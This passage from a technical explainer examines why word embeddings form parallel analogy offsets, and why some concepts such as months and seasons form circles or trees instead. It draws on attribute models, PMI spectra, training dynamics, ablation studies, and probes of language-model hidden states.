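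| queen | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

The four entries at the top left are the two-by-two gender table (1.5 for agreement, 0.5 for disagreement) multiplied by 1.6, and the four at the top right are the same table multiplied by 0.4. Replacing each entry of one table with that entry times a whole second table gives the Kronecker product of the two tables. A third attribute would expand every entry into a two-by-two block again, and d attributes give a table for 2^d words.

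### The modes of a Kronecker product

Each mode of a Kronecker product is formed by choosing one eigenvector from each small table and multiplying their scores. The mode's eigenvalue is the product of the chosen eigenvectors' eigenvalues. The small table for an attribute of strength s has two eigenvectors, (1, 1) with eigenvalue 2 and (−1, 1) with eigenvalue 2s, so two attributes give four modes.

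| Mode | man | woman | king | queen | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Royalty | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 × 2 = 2.4 |
| Gender | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Royalty × gender | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.2 × 1 = 1.2 |

The last mode is the pattern that failed the test above. With more attributes, there is still one constant mode and one mode per attribute, but the products soon outnumber them. Eight attributes have 28 products of two, 56 products of three, and so on, which brings the total number of modes to 256.

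The constant and attribute modes always give exact parallelograms. The attribute list for *queen* equals the list for *king* minus the list for *man* plus the list for *woman*, entry by entry. Any score that is a constant plus a weighted sum of attributes satisfies the same equation, whatever the weights, so an embedding whose coordinates are all such scores satisfies it too. A product of two attributes does not. In the royalty × gender mode, *king* minus *man* plus *woman* is −3, while *queen* scores 1.

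### When a product arrives too early

An embedding keeps only the strongest modes, so parallel offsets depend on the attributes being stronger than their products. Adding a third attribute, grammatical number, with strength 0.2 gives a vocabulary of eight words, from *man* to *queens*. The eigenvalues of the ratio table are then 8 for the constant, 4.8 for royalty, 4 for gender, 2.4 for royalty × gender, 1.6 for number, and less than 1 for the other products. The product of the two strong attributes is therefore stronger than the weak attribute.

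In a three-dimensional embedding, the words vary only in royalty and gender, so the gender offsets are exactly parallel and each plural has the same position as its singular. The fourth dimension is the product of royalty and gender. A word's coordinate is ±√s along an attribute and ±√(s₁s₂) along a product, so the offset from *man* to *woman* becomes 1.41 along gender and −1.10 along the product, while the offset from *king* to *queen* becomes 1.41 and +1.10. The cosine between the two offsets drops from 1 to 0.25. *King* minus *man* plus *woman* is now 2.19 units from *queen* and only 1.79 from *king*. The usual rule of excluding the question words as answers doesn't help, because *kings* has the same position as *king*. The fifth dimension separates *kings* from *king* by number, but *kings* is then 2.00 units from the result, still closer than *queen*.

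Plural offsets are exactly parallel in this five-dimensional embedding because it has no product mode that involves grammatical number. A product mode distorts only the parallelograms that combine the attributes it multiplies.

The products come after the individual attributes if all attributes are weak and about equally strong. With strengths of 0.06, 0.05 and 0.02, for example, the strongest product is only 0.003. Korchinski and colleagues simulated eight attributes of nearly equal strength and found that the eigenvalues for single attributes formed one band and those for products of two attributes formed a separate band below it. When the strengths varied widely, as they do in real text, the bands merged. The ratio table alone therefore cannot explain why parallel offsets are so common.

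### What the logarithm removes

The logarithm turns a product of factors into a sum. In the PMI table, an attribute adds log(1 + s) if two words agree on it and log(1 − s) if they disagree. This is the same as adding a fixed amount and then adding or subtracting

γ = ½ log [(1 + s) / (1 − s)]

PMI is then a constant plus one such term per attribute. No term involves two attributes at once, so every product mode has an eigenvalue of exactly zero. The invented four-word PMI table in the first section has this form. Royalty adds or subtracts 0.5, gender adds or subtracts 0.25, and the table has only two modes.

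Word2vec comes closer to factorizing M*, which flattens large PMI values and so brings some of the products back. For the three-attribute example, the eigenvalues of the three tables are:

| Mode | Ratio r | M* | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 8 | −2.58 | −3.10 |
| Royalty | 4.8 | 4.82 | 5.55 |
| Gender | 4 | 3.72 | 4.39 |
| Royalty × gender | 2.4 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Number | 1.6 | 1.34 | 1.62 |
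| Royalty × number | 0.96 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Gender × number | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0 |
| All three | 0.48 | −0.21 | 0 |

In M*, all three attribute modes are stronger than any product mode. Word2vec learns stronger modes first, so its offsets would be parallel while it is learning the attributes. Even after the royalty × gender mode is added, the cosine between the two gender offsets is 0.79, compared with 0.25 for the ratio table. The constant mode has a negative eigenvalue in both M* and PMI, so tied word vectors cannot represent it. This does not affect offsets, because the constant is the same for every word and cancels when one word's vector is subtracted from another's.

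PMI is the ideal table in this model, where no pair of words has a ratio of zero. It did badly on real text because some pairs rarely or never occur together. When Korchinski and colleagues tested PMI on Wikipedia, they added 0.01 to every ratio before taking the logarithm, so that no entry could fall below −4.6. This version did better on analogies than the plain ratios.

The result also holds when the model is not symmetric. If only a fifth of the words in a text are royal, for instance, and two royal words have a factor of 1.6, then the factor must be 0.85 for a mixed pair and 1.04 for two words that are not royal. Taking the logarithm adds a term for each word but still no products of different attributes, so the parallelograms remain exact. Korchinski and colleagues also allow a neutral value for words like *table* that have no gender. This adds a weak pattern that separates neutral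 words from gendered ones. *King* and *queen* have the same score in this pattern, so it does not change the offset between them.

### Earlier explanations

"GloVe: Global Vectors for Word Representation" offered an intuition in 2014. For any word χ, the ratio of how often it occurs near *king* to how often it occurs near *queen* should be about the same as the ratio for *man* and *woman*: near 1 for *food*, above 1 for *he*, and below 1 for *she*. In the attribute model, the two ratios are exactly equal. With a gender strength of 0.5, both are 1.5/0.5 = 3 for every masculine χ and 1/3 for every feminine one. The model derives the equal ratios from independent attributes, whereas earlier theories mostly assumed equal ratios.

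Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, proved that equal ratios and parallel offsets are equivalent if the inner products reproduce PMI exactly. With w for a word's own vector and c for its separate vector as a neighbor,

log [ p(χ | king) / p(χ | queen) ] = PMI(χ, king) − PMI(χ, queen) = c(χ)·(w(king) − w(queen))

If this equals the corresponding expression for *man* and *woman* for every χ, then the difference between the two offsets is orthogonal to every neighbor vector. Since the neighbor vectors span the whole space, the difference must be zero.

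They also expressed the side lengths of the parallelogram in terms of co-occurrence statistics. Under further assumptions, the squared distance between two words decreases linearly with PMI(x, y) + log P(x, y), so pairs with the same offset must have the same value of this sum. Across 14 types of analogy, accuracy was lower when the sum varied more between pairs (a correlation of −0.70). Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, objected that in more than two dimensions a shape can have equal opposite sides without being a parallelogram. The current version of the theorem also requires the four words to lie in one plane.

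The theorem's main weakness is that it assumes exact reconstruction. The eigenvalues of real PMI tail off gradually over a great many modes, and 200 dimensions cannot reproduce them all. The theorem does not cover what remains after the weaker modes are dropped, or which analogies appear first. It does help explain why some analogies fail. Analogies between well-known countries and their capitals were 95.4% accurate, and the median pair occurred together 3,436.5 times in Wikipedia. For countries and currencies, accuracy was 9.2% and the median pair occurred together 19 times. With so few occurrences, chance alone can make two pairs' statistics differ.

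In *RAND-WALK*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2015) dealt with low-dimensional embeddings directly. In their model of text, a vector c for the current topic drifts slowly, and the probability of producing word w at each step is proportional to exp(c·v), where v is the vector of w. If the word vectors point evenly in all directions, PMI is approximately the inner product of two word vectors divided by the number of dimensions. But when they trained vectors to match PMI, the average error was 17%, larger than the typical gap between the best and second-best answers to an analogy question.

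They argue that analogies work anyway because the errors average out. They assume that the ratios are equal apart from noise, so each word χ in the vocabulary gives one noisy equation for the offset, and there are far more equations than dimensions. Solving them together multiplies the relative error by √(d/n) for d dimensions and n words. With 300 dimensions and their vocabulary of 68,430 words, the error shrinks about 15-fold.

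Korchinski and colleagues object that word vectors spread evenly in all directions would give the PMI matrix d identical eigenvalues, while its actual eigenvalues vary widely. Identical eigenvalues would also mean that word2vec learned every direction at the same time. This is a strong objection to the derivation of PMI but a weaker one to the averaging argument, which requires only that the weakest direction not be too weak. Arora and colleagues found that the root mean square spread of the vectors along a direction was 3.1 times the smallest spread for the version of word2vec discussed here, and 10.1 times for another version. Eigenvalues are squares of these spreads, so the corresponding factors are about 10 and 100. The vectors are therefore far from evenly spread, though they may be even enough for errors to average out. The attribute model needs similar averaging to cope with noise.

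Allen and Hospedales call two sets of words paraphrases if the same words tend to surround them when the words in each set occur together. They proved that the PMI values of *queen* equal those of *king* minus *man* plus *woman*, plus explicit error terms. One error is small if {*king*, *woman*} paraphrases {*man*, *queen*}. The others depend on the statistical dependence between the words within each pair, and they cancel if this dependence is the same for both pairs. The equation always holds, so it explains analogies only if the errors are small.

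Paraphrases don't seem to explain why word offsets are parallel. Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, tested this explanation on 100 million characters of Wikipedia, using windows of five words. Only 16% of the pairs it needs, such as *king* with *woman*, ever occurred together, yet word2vec trained with the same text and window solved analogies about as well as expected. For each pair that did occur, Fournier and Dunbar ranked all pairs of 10,000 common words by how closely they paraphrased it. The pair that the analogy predicts usually ranked in the millions. The combined dependence errors were roughly three to nine times as large as the paraphrase error.

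Fournier and Dunbar measured errors across the whole vocabulary, but the spectrum is broad and an embedding keeps only some of its directions. Allen and Hospedales had noted that an error can vanish when the dimensions are reduced, so errors that are large in the full table could still be small in the embedding. If so, the parallelogram comes from the choice of directions rather than from paraphrasing. The equation still correctly describes everything that has to cancel. The attribute model avoids the problem of missing data because, like word2vec, it uses only the co-occurrence of two words at a time.

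### Attributes that are not independent

Independence means that being feminine changes a word's co-occurrences in the same way for royalty as for other people. Otherwise, the PMI table contains an interaction term between royalty and gender, and the product mode returns. If this interaction were a tenth as strong as gender in the PMI table, the cosine between the two gender offsets would fall from 1 to 0.9/1.1 ≈ 0.82.

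Measured offsets are much less parallel than that. In tests by Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, the average cosine between offsets for inflections was 0.295. If offsets have equal lengths and the parts they don't share are unrelated, about 70% of the squared length of a typical offset is specific to its word pair. The attribute model accounts for the shared 30%, and the rest must come from interactions, noise and anything else the model leaves out.

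Words with several senses can disrupt parallel offsets. Korchinski and colleagues mention *bank*, whose co-occurrence counts mix rivers with money. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect "open is to closed as high is to low" to fail because all four words have many senses. Some attributes also do not fit a list of independent binary choices. Some of these are hierarchical. For example, whether something is a mammal or a bird matters only if it is an animal. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* extends the approach to hierarchical attributes. Others are continuous, such as the time of year or a city's latitude, and *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* shows that they produce curves instead of parallelograms.

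Random noise does much less harm. Suppose every PMI entry for n words has an independent random error with standard deviation σ. The largest eigenvalue of the errors is about 2σ√n, while an attribute's eigenvalue is nγ, which grows much faster with the vocabulary. If σ = 1, a typical error multiplies or divides a co-occurrence ratio by about 2.7. For 10,000 words, the largest eigenvalue of these errors is about 200. An attribute's eigenvalue exceeds this if γ is above 0.02, so changing co-occurrence by slightly more than 2% is enough. In simulations with 256 words and noise of about this size, Korchinski and colleagues still found excellent analogy accuracy at suitable dimensions.

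This robustness applies only to errors that are independent from entry to entry. An interaction between two attributes affects the whole table consistently, so its eigenvalue grows as fast as an attribute's, and a larger vocabulary does not average it away. Similarly, a second sense of a word changes the word's entire row, which moves that word out of its parallelograms but has little effect on other words.

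The model also assumes at first that every combination of attributes exists as a word, which is false. Korchinski and colleagues relaxed this assumption by keeping a random 15% (about 614) of the 4,096 words that 12 attributes allow, which removes about 98% of the co-occurrence table. Even with moderate noise added, embeddings with at least 12 dimensions still solved analogies very well. In the PMI version, missing words alone cannot distort a parallelogram, because the coordinates of the remaining words are still weighted sums of their attributes.

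Real vocabularies are not random samples, however. If most royal words in a text are masculine, the scores for royalty and gender are correlated across the vocabulary, and the modes of the table become mixtures of the two. The word vectors still form parallelograms, because a mixture of attributes is still a weighted sum. But no single mode corresponds to gender, and a gender offset has a component along each mixed mode. This may partly explain why Karkada and colleagues found the offset from *going* to *went* spread over a handful of modes.

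## Does a concept's offset keep getting cleaner as training continues?

The offset from *going* to *went* changes each time word2vec learns another mode. It becomes more like the offset from *seeing* to *saw* if the scores in the new mode change by the same amount for both pairs, and less like it if the changes are unrelated. Karkada and colleagues found that agreement between offsets grows faster than noise early in training, and noise grows faster later. Offsets therefore become cleaner and then noisier, often without any drop in analogy accuracy.

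### Dimension as a stand-in for time

Karkada and colleagues saw this by comparing finished embeddings of different dimensions, which they calculated from M*, rather than by following a training run. A large model that has learned 50 modes so far matches a finished 50-dimensional model, so adding dimensions one at a time gives the same sequence of stages as training a single large model. The stages take different amounts of training time, since weaker modes take longer to learn.

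The equivalence is exact only if each mode finishes growing before the next one starts. Suppose three modes have eigenvalues of 5, 4.5 and 4. With a starting variance of 10⁻²⁴, when the strongest mode reaches half of its final strength, the other two are at 0.4% and 0.001% of theirs. With a starting variance of 0.01, which is about what word2vec normally uses, they are already at 37% and 27% by that point. A fully trained model has no partly grown directions, whatever its dimension. The unequal weights in real word2vec also mix the modes slightly.

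At the very start of training, a model can also behave differently from the equivalent finished model with fewer dimensions. *Solvable Dynamics of Self-Supervised Word Embeddings and the Emergence of Analogical Reasoning* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, describes a related model trained on a vocabulary of 1,000 words with a starting variance of 10⁻²⁴. Its analogy accuracy briefly peaked at about a tenth of the time needed to learn the first mode, when the equivalent finished model would have no dimensions.

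The growth rates suggest a reason for the early peak. The analogy test rescales every vector to length 1, so the vectors' tiny size at that point doesn't affect the score. With eigenvalues of 10, 5 and 1, the spread along the strongest direction at the peak is only about four times the spread along the next, so the vectors still differ in several directions. By the time the model has learned the strongest mode, the ratio is over a million and the vectors lie almost on a line. The early peak did not appear with a loss closer to word2vec's and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, where the directions took about as long to line up with the modes as the modes took to grow.

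### Thirty offsets in one matrix

To measure how similar a relation's offsets are, Karkada and colleagues wrote the offsets of about 30 word pairs as the rows of a matrix R. They computed the Gram matrix G = RRᵀ, which contains the inner product of every pair of offsets, with the offsets' squared lengths on the diagonal. If all the offsets are identical, G has a single nonzero eigenvalue. If they are equally long and perpendicular to one another, all its eigenvalues are equal.

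In the first section's example, every offset was the sum of a shared vector of length 1 and a private vector of length 3. With 30 such offsets, each diagonal entry of G is 10 and every other entry is 1, so one eigenvalue is 39 and the other 29 are all 9. The cosine between any two offsets is only 0.1, but the shared part still stands out clearly because it adds up across all 30 offsets and the private parts do not.

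In real embeddings the private parts are not exactly perpendicular, so their eigenvalues spread out by an amount that random matrix theory predicts. For a table of 30 rows and 120 columns filled with independent random numbers that average zero, the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix lie roughly between 0.25 and 2.25 times their average. Their distribution is called the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, and the eigenvalues that follow it are called the bulk. A spiked random matrix model adds one fixed pattern to the noise. One eigenvalue, called the spike, rises above the bulk only if the pattern is strong enough.

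Karkada and colleagues found a bulk and a single spike across relations and dimensions. The average offset accounted for more than 90% of the spike in every category of the analogy test, so the spike represents what the word pairs have in common.

The model describes the offsets better than it predicts them, because Karkada and colleagues adjusted the shape of the bulk by hand to fit the data. The best fit often implied far fewer dimensions than the embeddings had, and they suspect that the noise is stronger in some directions than in others. The theory also applies to very large matrices, and they were somewhat surprised that it fit so well with only 30 pairs.

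A test in the earlier version also supports the idea. Karkada and colleagues replaced the offsets of a relation with random vectors that had the same average and covariance (the pattern of spread around the average). They could still use these vectors to accurately predict the dimension at which a model would begin to solve each of four types of analogy. The details of individual offsets, beyond the average and covariance, therefore seem to matter little for when a model starts to solve a type of analogy.

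### Signal against noise

Karkada and colleagues measure how far the spike stands out with a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = largest eigenvalue × rank / trace

The rank is the number of nonzero eigenvalues and the trace is their sum, so the ratio compares the largest eigenvalue with the average nonzero one. For eigenvalues of 6, 1 and 1, it is 6 × 3/8 = 2.25. Suppose the model learns more modes and the eigenvalues become 8, 4 and 3. The ratio falls to 8 × 3/15 = 1.6 because the signal has grown by only a third, while the other two eigenvalues have quadrupled and tripled.

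A new dimension only adds to G, so it can never lower an eigenvalue. Later training in the solved model therefore does not erase the shared part of the offsets, and the ratio falls only because the noise grows faster.

Some of the early rise in the ratio occurs because the ratio cannot exceed the rank. In a one-dimensional embedding, it is 1 no matter how well the offsets agree. Once the embedding has more dimensions than there are word pairs, the rank normally stays at the number of pairs, and the ratio depends only on the largest eigenvalue's share of the sum of the eigenvalues. If 30 offsets have equal lengths and the cosine between any two is c, the ratio is 1 + 29c, so a ratio of 3.9 corresponds to a cosine of only 0.1.

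For the relations in the analogy test, the ratio rises as the model learns its first modes and later falls. A few modes dominate the offset from *going* to *went*, and many of them relate to history or change over time. After the model has learned the modes that dominate a relation's offset, most further modes add more noise than signal. Relations whose ratio peaked higher also tended to have higher analogy scores.

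However, a high ratio does not prove that the offsets lead to the right partners. The average offset from countries to capitals is the average capital minus the average country, so it stays the same if the capitals are shuffled among the countries. Since the average offset makes up nearly all of the spike, shuffling would barely change the spike and would lower the ratio only by making the individual offsets longer and noisier. For example, if the cosine between any two of 30 shuffled offsets were still 0.1, their ratio would be 3.9, even though every country was paired with the wrong capital.

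### Why accuracy can stay high

Analogy accuracy often stays high while the ratio falls, because a correct answer only has to be closer to the predicted point than any other word is. In an example from Karkada and colleagues, *Japan* + (*Paris* − *France*) should land near *Tokyo*. As the number of dimensions grows, the predicted point gets farther from *Tokyo*, but so do the other candidate words.

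Random vectors illustrate how large this effect can be. If 10,000 words pointed in random directions, the word closest to a given point would typically have a cosine of about 0.5 with it in 50 dimensions and about 0.26 in 200. A prediction's cosine with *Tokyo* could therefore drop from 0.7 in 50 dimensions to 0.4 in 200, and *Tokyo* would typically still be the nearest word. Real words cluster by topic, so their nearest neighbors are closer than this, but they also move apart as dimensions are added.

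Karkada and colleagues found that the average cosine between the predicted point and the right answer fell sharply as the dimension of their embeddings grew. But when they divided this average by the cosine between the right answer and its closest neighbor outside the analogy, the ratio stayed roughly level at high dimensions.

Accuracy also depends on more than the offsets. Apart from vector lengths, the score of *Tokyo* in this analogy is the sum of three inner products:

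*Japan*·*Tokyo* + (*Paris* − *France*)·(*Tokyo* − *Japan*) + (*Paris* − *France*)·*Japan*

Only the middle term measures whether the offsets agree. The last term is the same for every candidate answer, and the first is large because *Japan* and *Tokyo* are similar words. Fournier and colleagues computed the three terms for word2vec embeddings trained on news and found that the middle term was almost always smaller than the first. *Tokyo* can therefore score highest mostly because it is close to *Japan*, especially since the test does not allow *Japan* itself as an answer.

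### Accuracy as dimensions are added

Karkada and colleagues trained models with between 1 and 200 dimensions. Accuracy on each type of analogy stayed below 5% up to a critical dimension, which varied widely between relations, and then improved steadily. A score that gives credit for near misses rose gradually instead, so the sudden start comes from the all-or-nothing scoring. The differences between relations arise because relations depend on different modes, not because of the scoring.

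Korchinski and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Wikipedia without training any models. They factorized co-occurrence tables for 10,000 words and tested the results on the 19,544 questions of the original word2vec analogy test, such as "*hand* is to *hands* as *rat* is to *rats*". Analogies began to work at low dimensions, though the exact dimension varied by relation. Factorizing the logarithm of the co-occurrence ratios worked better than factorizing the ratios themselves, and with the logarithm, accuracy leveled off at high dimensions.

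Their attribute model predicts this advantage because the logarithm removes product modes. In simulations with attributes of widely varying strength, embeddings from the ratio table solved fewer analogies as added dimensions introduced these modes. Embeddings from the logarithm solved every analogy once they had as many dimensions as there were attributes, and continued to do so as more dimensions were added.

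With random noise in the table, even the logarithm eventually fails as dimensions are added. For n words and errors with standard deviation σ, the eigenvalue estimates in the previous section imply that on the order of √n/σ noise modes add as much spread as one attribute. In the simulations of Korchinski and colleagues, accuracy broke down at dimensions that followed this rule across several vocabulary sizes and noise levels. For 10,000 words and σ = 1, the rule gives about 100 dimensions, though the exact number depends on the strength of the attributes. The leveling off on Wikipedia indicates that the errors in real text are not simply independent noise of this size.

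### Removing the example pairs

The modes that an offset depends on are patterns across the whole vocabulary. If they are also what makes offsets parallel, a model should not need to see *king* near *queen* or *Spain* near *Madrid* to learn the relation. Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020), in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, tested this by deleting every sentence that contained both words of any example pair for a relation. They then retrained word2vec from scratch, in a variant that predicts each word from all its neighbors together. These are their results for 300-dimensional embeddings trained on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia:

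| Relation | Accuracy, full text | Accuracy, pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality adjectives | 95.9% | 94.9% |
| Family (male–female) | 78.1% | 73.3% |
| Capitals, all countries | 66.8% | 48.1% |
| Capitals, common countries | 61.9% | 54.6% |
| Currencies | 31.4% | 28.5% |
| Cities and US states | 19.7% | 12.6% |
| Average | 59.0% | 52.0% |

Most of the ability survives, but the losses are largest for capitals and cities. In a parallel experiment on web text, Chiang and colleagues asked what is to *Spain* as *Canberra* is to *Australia*. After the removal, *Madrid* ranked fifth, and the top two answers were *Barcelona* and *Valencia*. The offset still led from a country to one of its major cities, but it no longer picked out the capital. Sentences that mention *Spain* and *Madrid* together may therefore matter less for the shared direction than for matching each country with the right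 city.

A stricter version of the test removed every sentence containing any two words from a relation's list, so that *king* could not occur with *woman* either. On Wikipedia the average was 52.5%, about the same as before. But on web text, accuracy for family relations fell from 91.1% to 69.8%, compared with 85.0% after removing only sentences with matched pairs. The stricter removal deleted 2.8 million sentences, so it is hard to say whether accuracy fell because the listed words no longer occurred together or because other information about them was lost.

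Korchinski and colleagues avoided this problem by editing the table instead of the text. They set the logarithm to zero for every matched pair, as if the two words occurred together as often as chance predicts. Accuracy on Wikipedia hardly changed, although the edit added noisy modes that spoiled the analogies at high dimensions.

The four-word PMI table from the first section shows why such an edit does so little. Setting the entries for *man*–*woman* and *king*–*queen* to zero lowers the royalty eigenvalue from 2 to 1.75 and raises the gender eigenvalue from 1 to 1.25, but leaves both patterns of scores unchanged. It also adds a weak product mode with an eigenvalue of 0.25. These changes are noticeable with only four words. But because each word has only one partner, no eigenvalue can change by more than the largest entry removed, however many words there are. The attributes' eigenvalues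 grow in proportion to the vocabulary, so with thousands of words, nearly all the evidence for gender comes from how *king* and *queen* co-occur with other words.

### When to stop, and how many dimensions to keep

Stopping training early or choosing a smaller dimension removes the later, noisier modes. But relations start to work at very different dimensions, so a limit that suits one relation may be too low for another to work at all. In the solved model, the 50 strongest directions of a fully trained 200-dimensional embedding are the same as a fully trained 50-dimensional embedding, so one can train the larger model and then drop the weaker directions separately for each relation. With real word2vec this works only approximately, because its modes mix.

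Whether to drop them depends on the use. The accuracy results give little reason to drop them when finding the nearest word, since the rivals move away as the noise grows. The noise in a single offset matters more when moving a word's vector along a concept, but averaging over many pairs also reduces it. In the example with a shared vector of length 1 and private vectors of length 3, a single offset has a cosine of 0.32 with the shared vector, while the average of 30 offsets has a cosine of 0.88.

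## Which concepts form circles or trees instead of parallel offsets?

The offsets from each month to the next cannot all be parallel. The twelve steps from January back to January add up to zero in any embedding, and twelve identical steps can do that only if each has length zero. Months differ by their position in a cycle, which a list of yes-or-no attributes describes badly. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues model such words with the main assumption that how often two of them occur together, relative to chance, depends only on the distance between them in the cycle. January and February then have the same entry in M* as July and August, and the strongest modes of such a table put the words on a circle.

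### Four seasons

Suppose the entry in M* is 0.9 for a season with itself, 0.1 for neighboring seasons and −0.3 for opposite ones:

| | spring | summer | autumn | winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spring | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| summer | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| autumn | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| winter | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Each row repeats the one above it, shifted by one place. The table has these modes:

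| Mode | spring | summer | autumn | winter | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring against autumn | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Summer against winter | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1.2 |
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Alternating | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.4 |

An embedding made from the first two modes has spring at (0.77, 0), summer at (0, 0.77), autumn at (−0.77, 0) and winter at (0, −0.77), a quarter turn apart on a circle. The step from spring to summer is (−0.77, 0.77), and the step from autumn to winter is the opposite, (0.77, −0.77). To answer "spring is to summer as autumn is to what?", we add the spring-to-summer step to autumn, which gives a point 2.19 units from winter and only 1.10 from autumn.

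The four seasons form a square, which is a parallelogram. But the offset from spring to summer equals the one from winter to autumn, which runs backward in time. *Man*, *woman*, *king* and *queen* would form the same square if royalty and gender were equally strong. Whether offsets are parallel therefore depends on the relation between the words as well as the shape they form.

The first two eigenvalues are equal because moving every season one place along turns the first mode into the second and leaves the table unchanged. Word2vec should therefore learn both directions together. By the S-curve formula, with a starting variance of 0.0001, both reach half strength at time 7.8, and the alternating mode reaches it at 20.7. The seasons form a small circle that grows, instead of first forming a line. Random starting weights hardly disturb this in 200 dimensions, because two random vectors are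 nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length.

### Months, years and places

The twelve months have a pair of modes that completes one cycle per year, a pair that completes two, and so on. In Wikipedia, the co-occurrence of two months falls roughly exponentially with the time between them. For many evenly spaced words, this makes the strength of the pair with n cycles proportional to 1/(1 + (πσn)²), where σ is the time, in half-years, over which co-occurrence drops by a factor of e, so pairs with fewer cycles are stronger. The one-cycle pair forms the circle, and the two-cycle pair bends it into a saddle.

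In real text, the eigenvalues in each pair are only approximately equal. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, measured the months' modes in 17 million words of Wikipedia. The eigenvalues were 2.17 and 1.59 for the pair with one cycle per year, and 0.88 and 0.76 for the pair with two. If a model learned only this small table, from the same starting variance as before, the first pair would reach half strength at times 4.6 and 6.1, and the second at 10.3 and 11.8. At time 5.5, the months would form an oval about twice as long as it is wide, and it would later become nearly round. A real model learns modes of the whole vocabulary, so these times only illustrate the order in which the months' modes develop.

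Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues looked for the predicted shapes in embeddings that they computed by factorizing M* for the 25,000 most common words in Wikipedia. The months formed a circle, except for *May*, which was out of place because *may* is also a verb. They then gave Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, the words "The month of the year is" followed by a month, and recorded the hidden state at the end. These vectors also formed a circle, and with the added context *May* was in its proper place. When the prompt contained only the month's name, *May* stayed out of place in every layer.

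The years from 1700 to 2020 form an open curve in both the embeddings and Gemma. The curve from Wikipedia has kinks at the two world wars, probably because so many articles discuss those years. A probe can read a year from such a curve by combining patterns that vary slowly and quickly over time, much as a Fourier series builds a straight line from waves. The year therefore has a linear concept direction, even though the curve bends and equal spans of time do not have equal offsets. For US states, the strongest patterns vary slowly across the map.

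The circle of months survives the same kind of deletion as analogies do. When Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues set every entry for a pair of months to zero, a 1,000-dimensional embedding still put the months in the right order on a circle. Many other words are seasonal. For example, *ski* occurs more often near *December* than near *August*. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from *one* to *seventeen* were not.

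All of these measurements concern finished embeddings and models. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) give a smaller example, also from a finished model, in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They trained a two-layer transformer on Wikipedia text to output the set of words that had appeared so far in a passage. Its output vectors placed the months in order on a circle, although its task involved no calendar arithmetic.

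### What a language model does with a circle

The seven weekdays can lie on a circle without the positions between them being meaningful. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved hidden states around the weekday circle at an early layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The output hardly changed near each weekday, where it was least sensitive to small movements, and changed quickly between weekdays. They found the same pattern in Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL.

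They also checked whether the gaps between weekdays encode the time of day, so that late Monday would lie closer to Tuesday. Adding a clock time shifted a weekday by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving a weekday along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted. These results fit the co-occurrence account, which predicts the positions of the seven words and does not require anything to lie between them.

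A model can represent the months as a circle without calculating by moving around that circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month is six months after August. The model represents the months as a circle at the input, adds the numbers in base 10, and converts the sum back to a circular form in its late layers. If the circle comes from word statistics, it can form even if the model doesn't need it for the calculation.

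### Why a hierarchy has no shared offset

The difference between a bird and a fish has no counterpart among plants. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart turn WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from general to specific, into a tree and count the steps between words. In Wikipedia text, the average entry of M* for a pair of words falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between them.

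Take four words, two plants and two animals. Suppose the entry in M* is 1 for a word with itself, 0.4 for two plants or two animals, and 0.1 for a plant and an animal. The modes are:

| Mode | flower | tree | bird | fish | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Plant against animal | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1.2 |
| Flower against tree | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Bird against fish | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.6 |

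The offset from *flower* to *tree* uses only the third mode, and the offset from *bird* to *fish* uses only the fourth, so the two are perpendicular.

The last two modes have equal eigenvalues, so their sum and difference are also modes. The sum, (1, −1, 1, −1), looks like an attribute that *flower* shares with *bird*. The difference, (1, −1, −1, 1), is the product of that attribute with the plant–animal distinction. Offsets are parallel in the attribute model because products are much weaker than attributes, but in a hierarchy the product is as strong as the attribute.

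The same formula applies to all three shapes in these small examples. For two word pairs, let a be the eigenvalue of the pattern that changes the same way in both pairs, and p the eigenvalue of the pattern that changes in opposite ways. If all modes are kept, the cosine between the two offsets is (a − p)/(a + p).

| Word pairs | a | p | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| *man*–*woman* and *king*–*queen* (PMI table from the first section) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
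| *flower*–*tree* and *bird*–*fish* | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| *spring*–*summer* and *autumn*–*winter* | 0.4 | 1.2 | −0.5 |

For the seasons, a is the eigenvalue of the alternating mode. The two-dimensional embedding left that mode out, so its cosine was −1.

### Broad distinctions before fine ones

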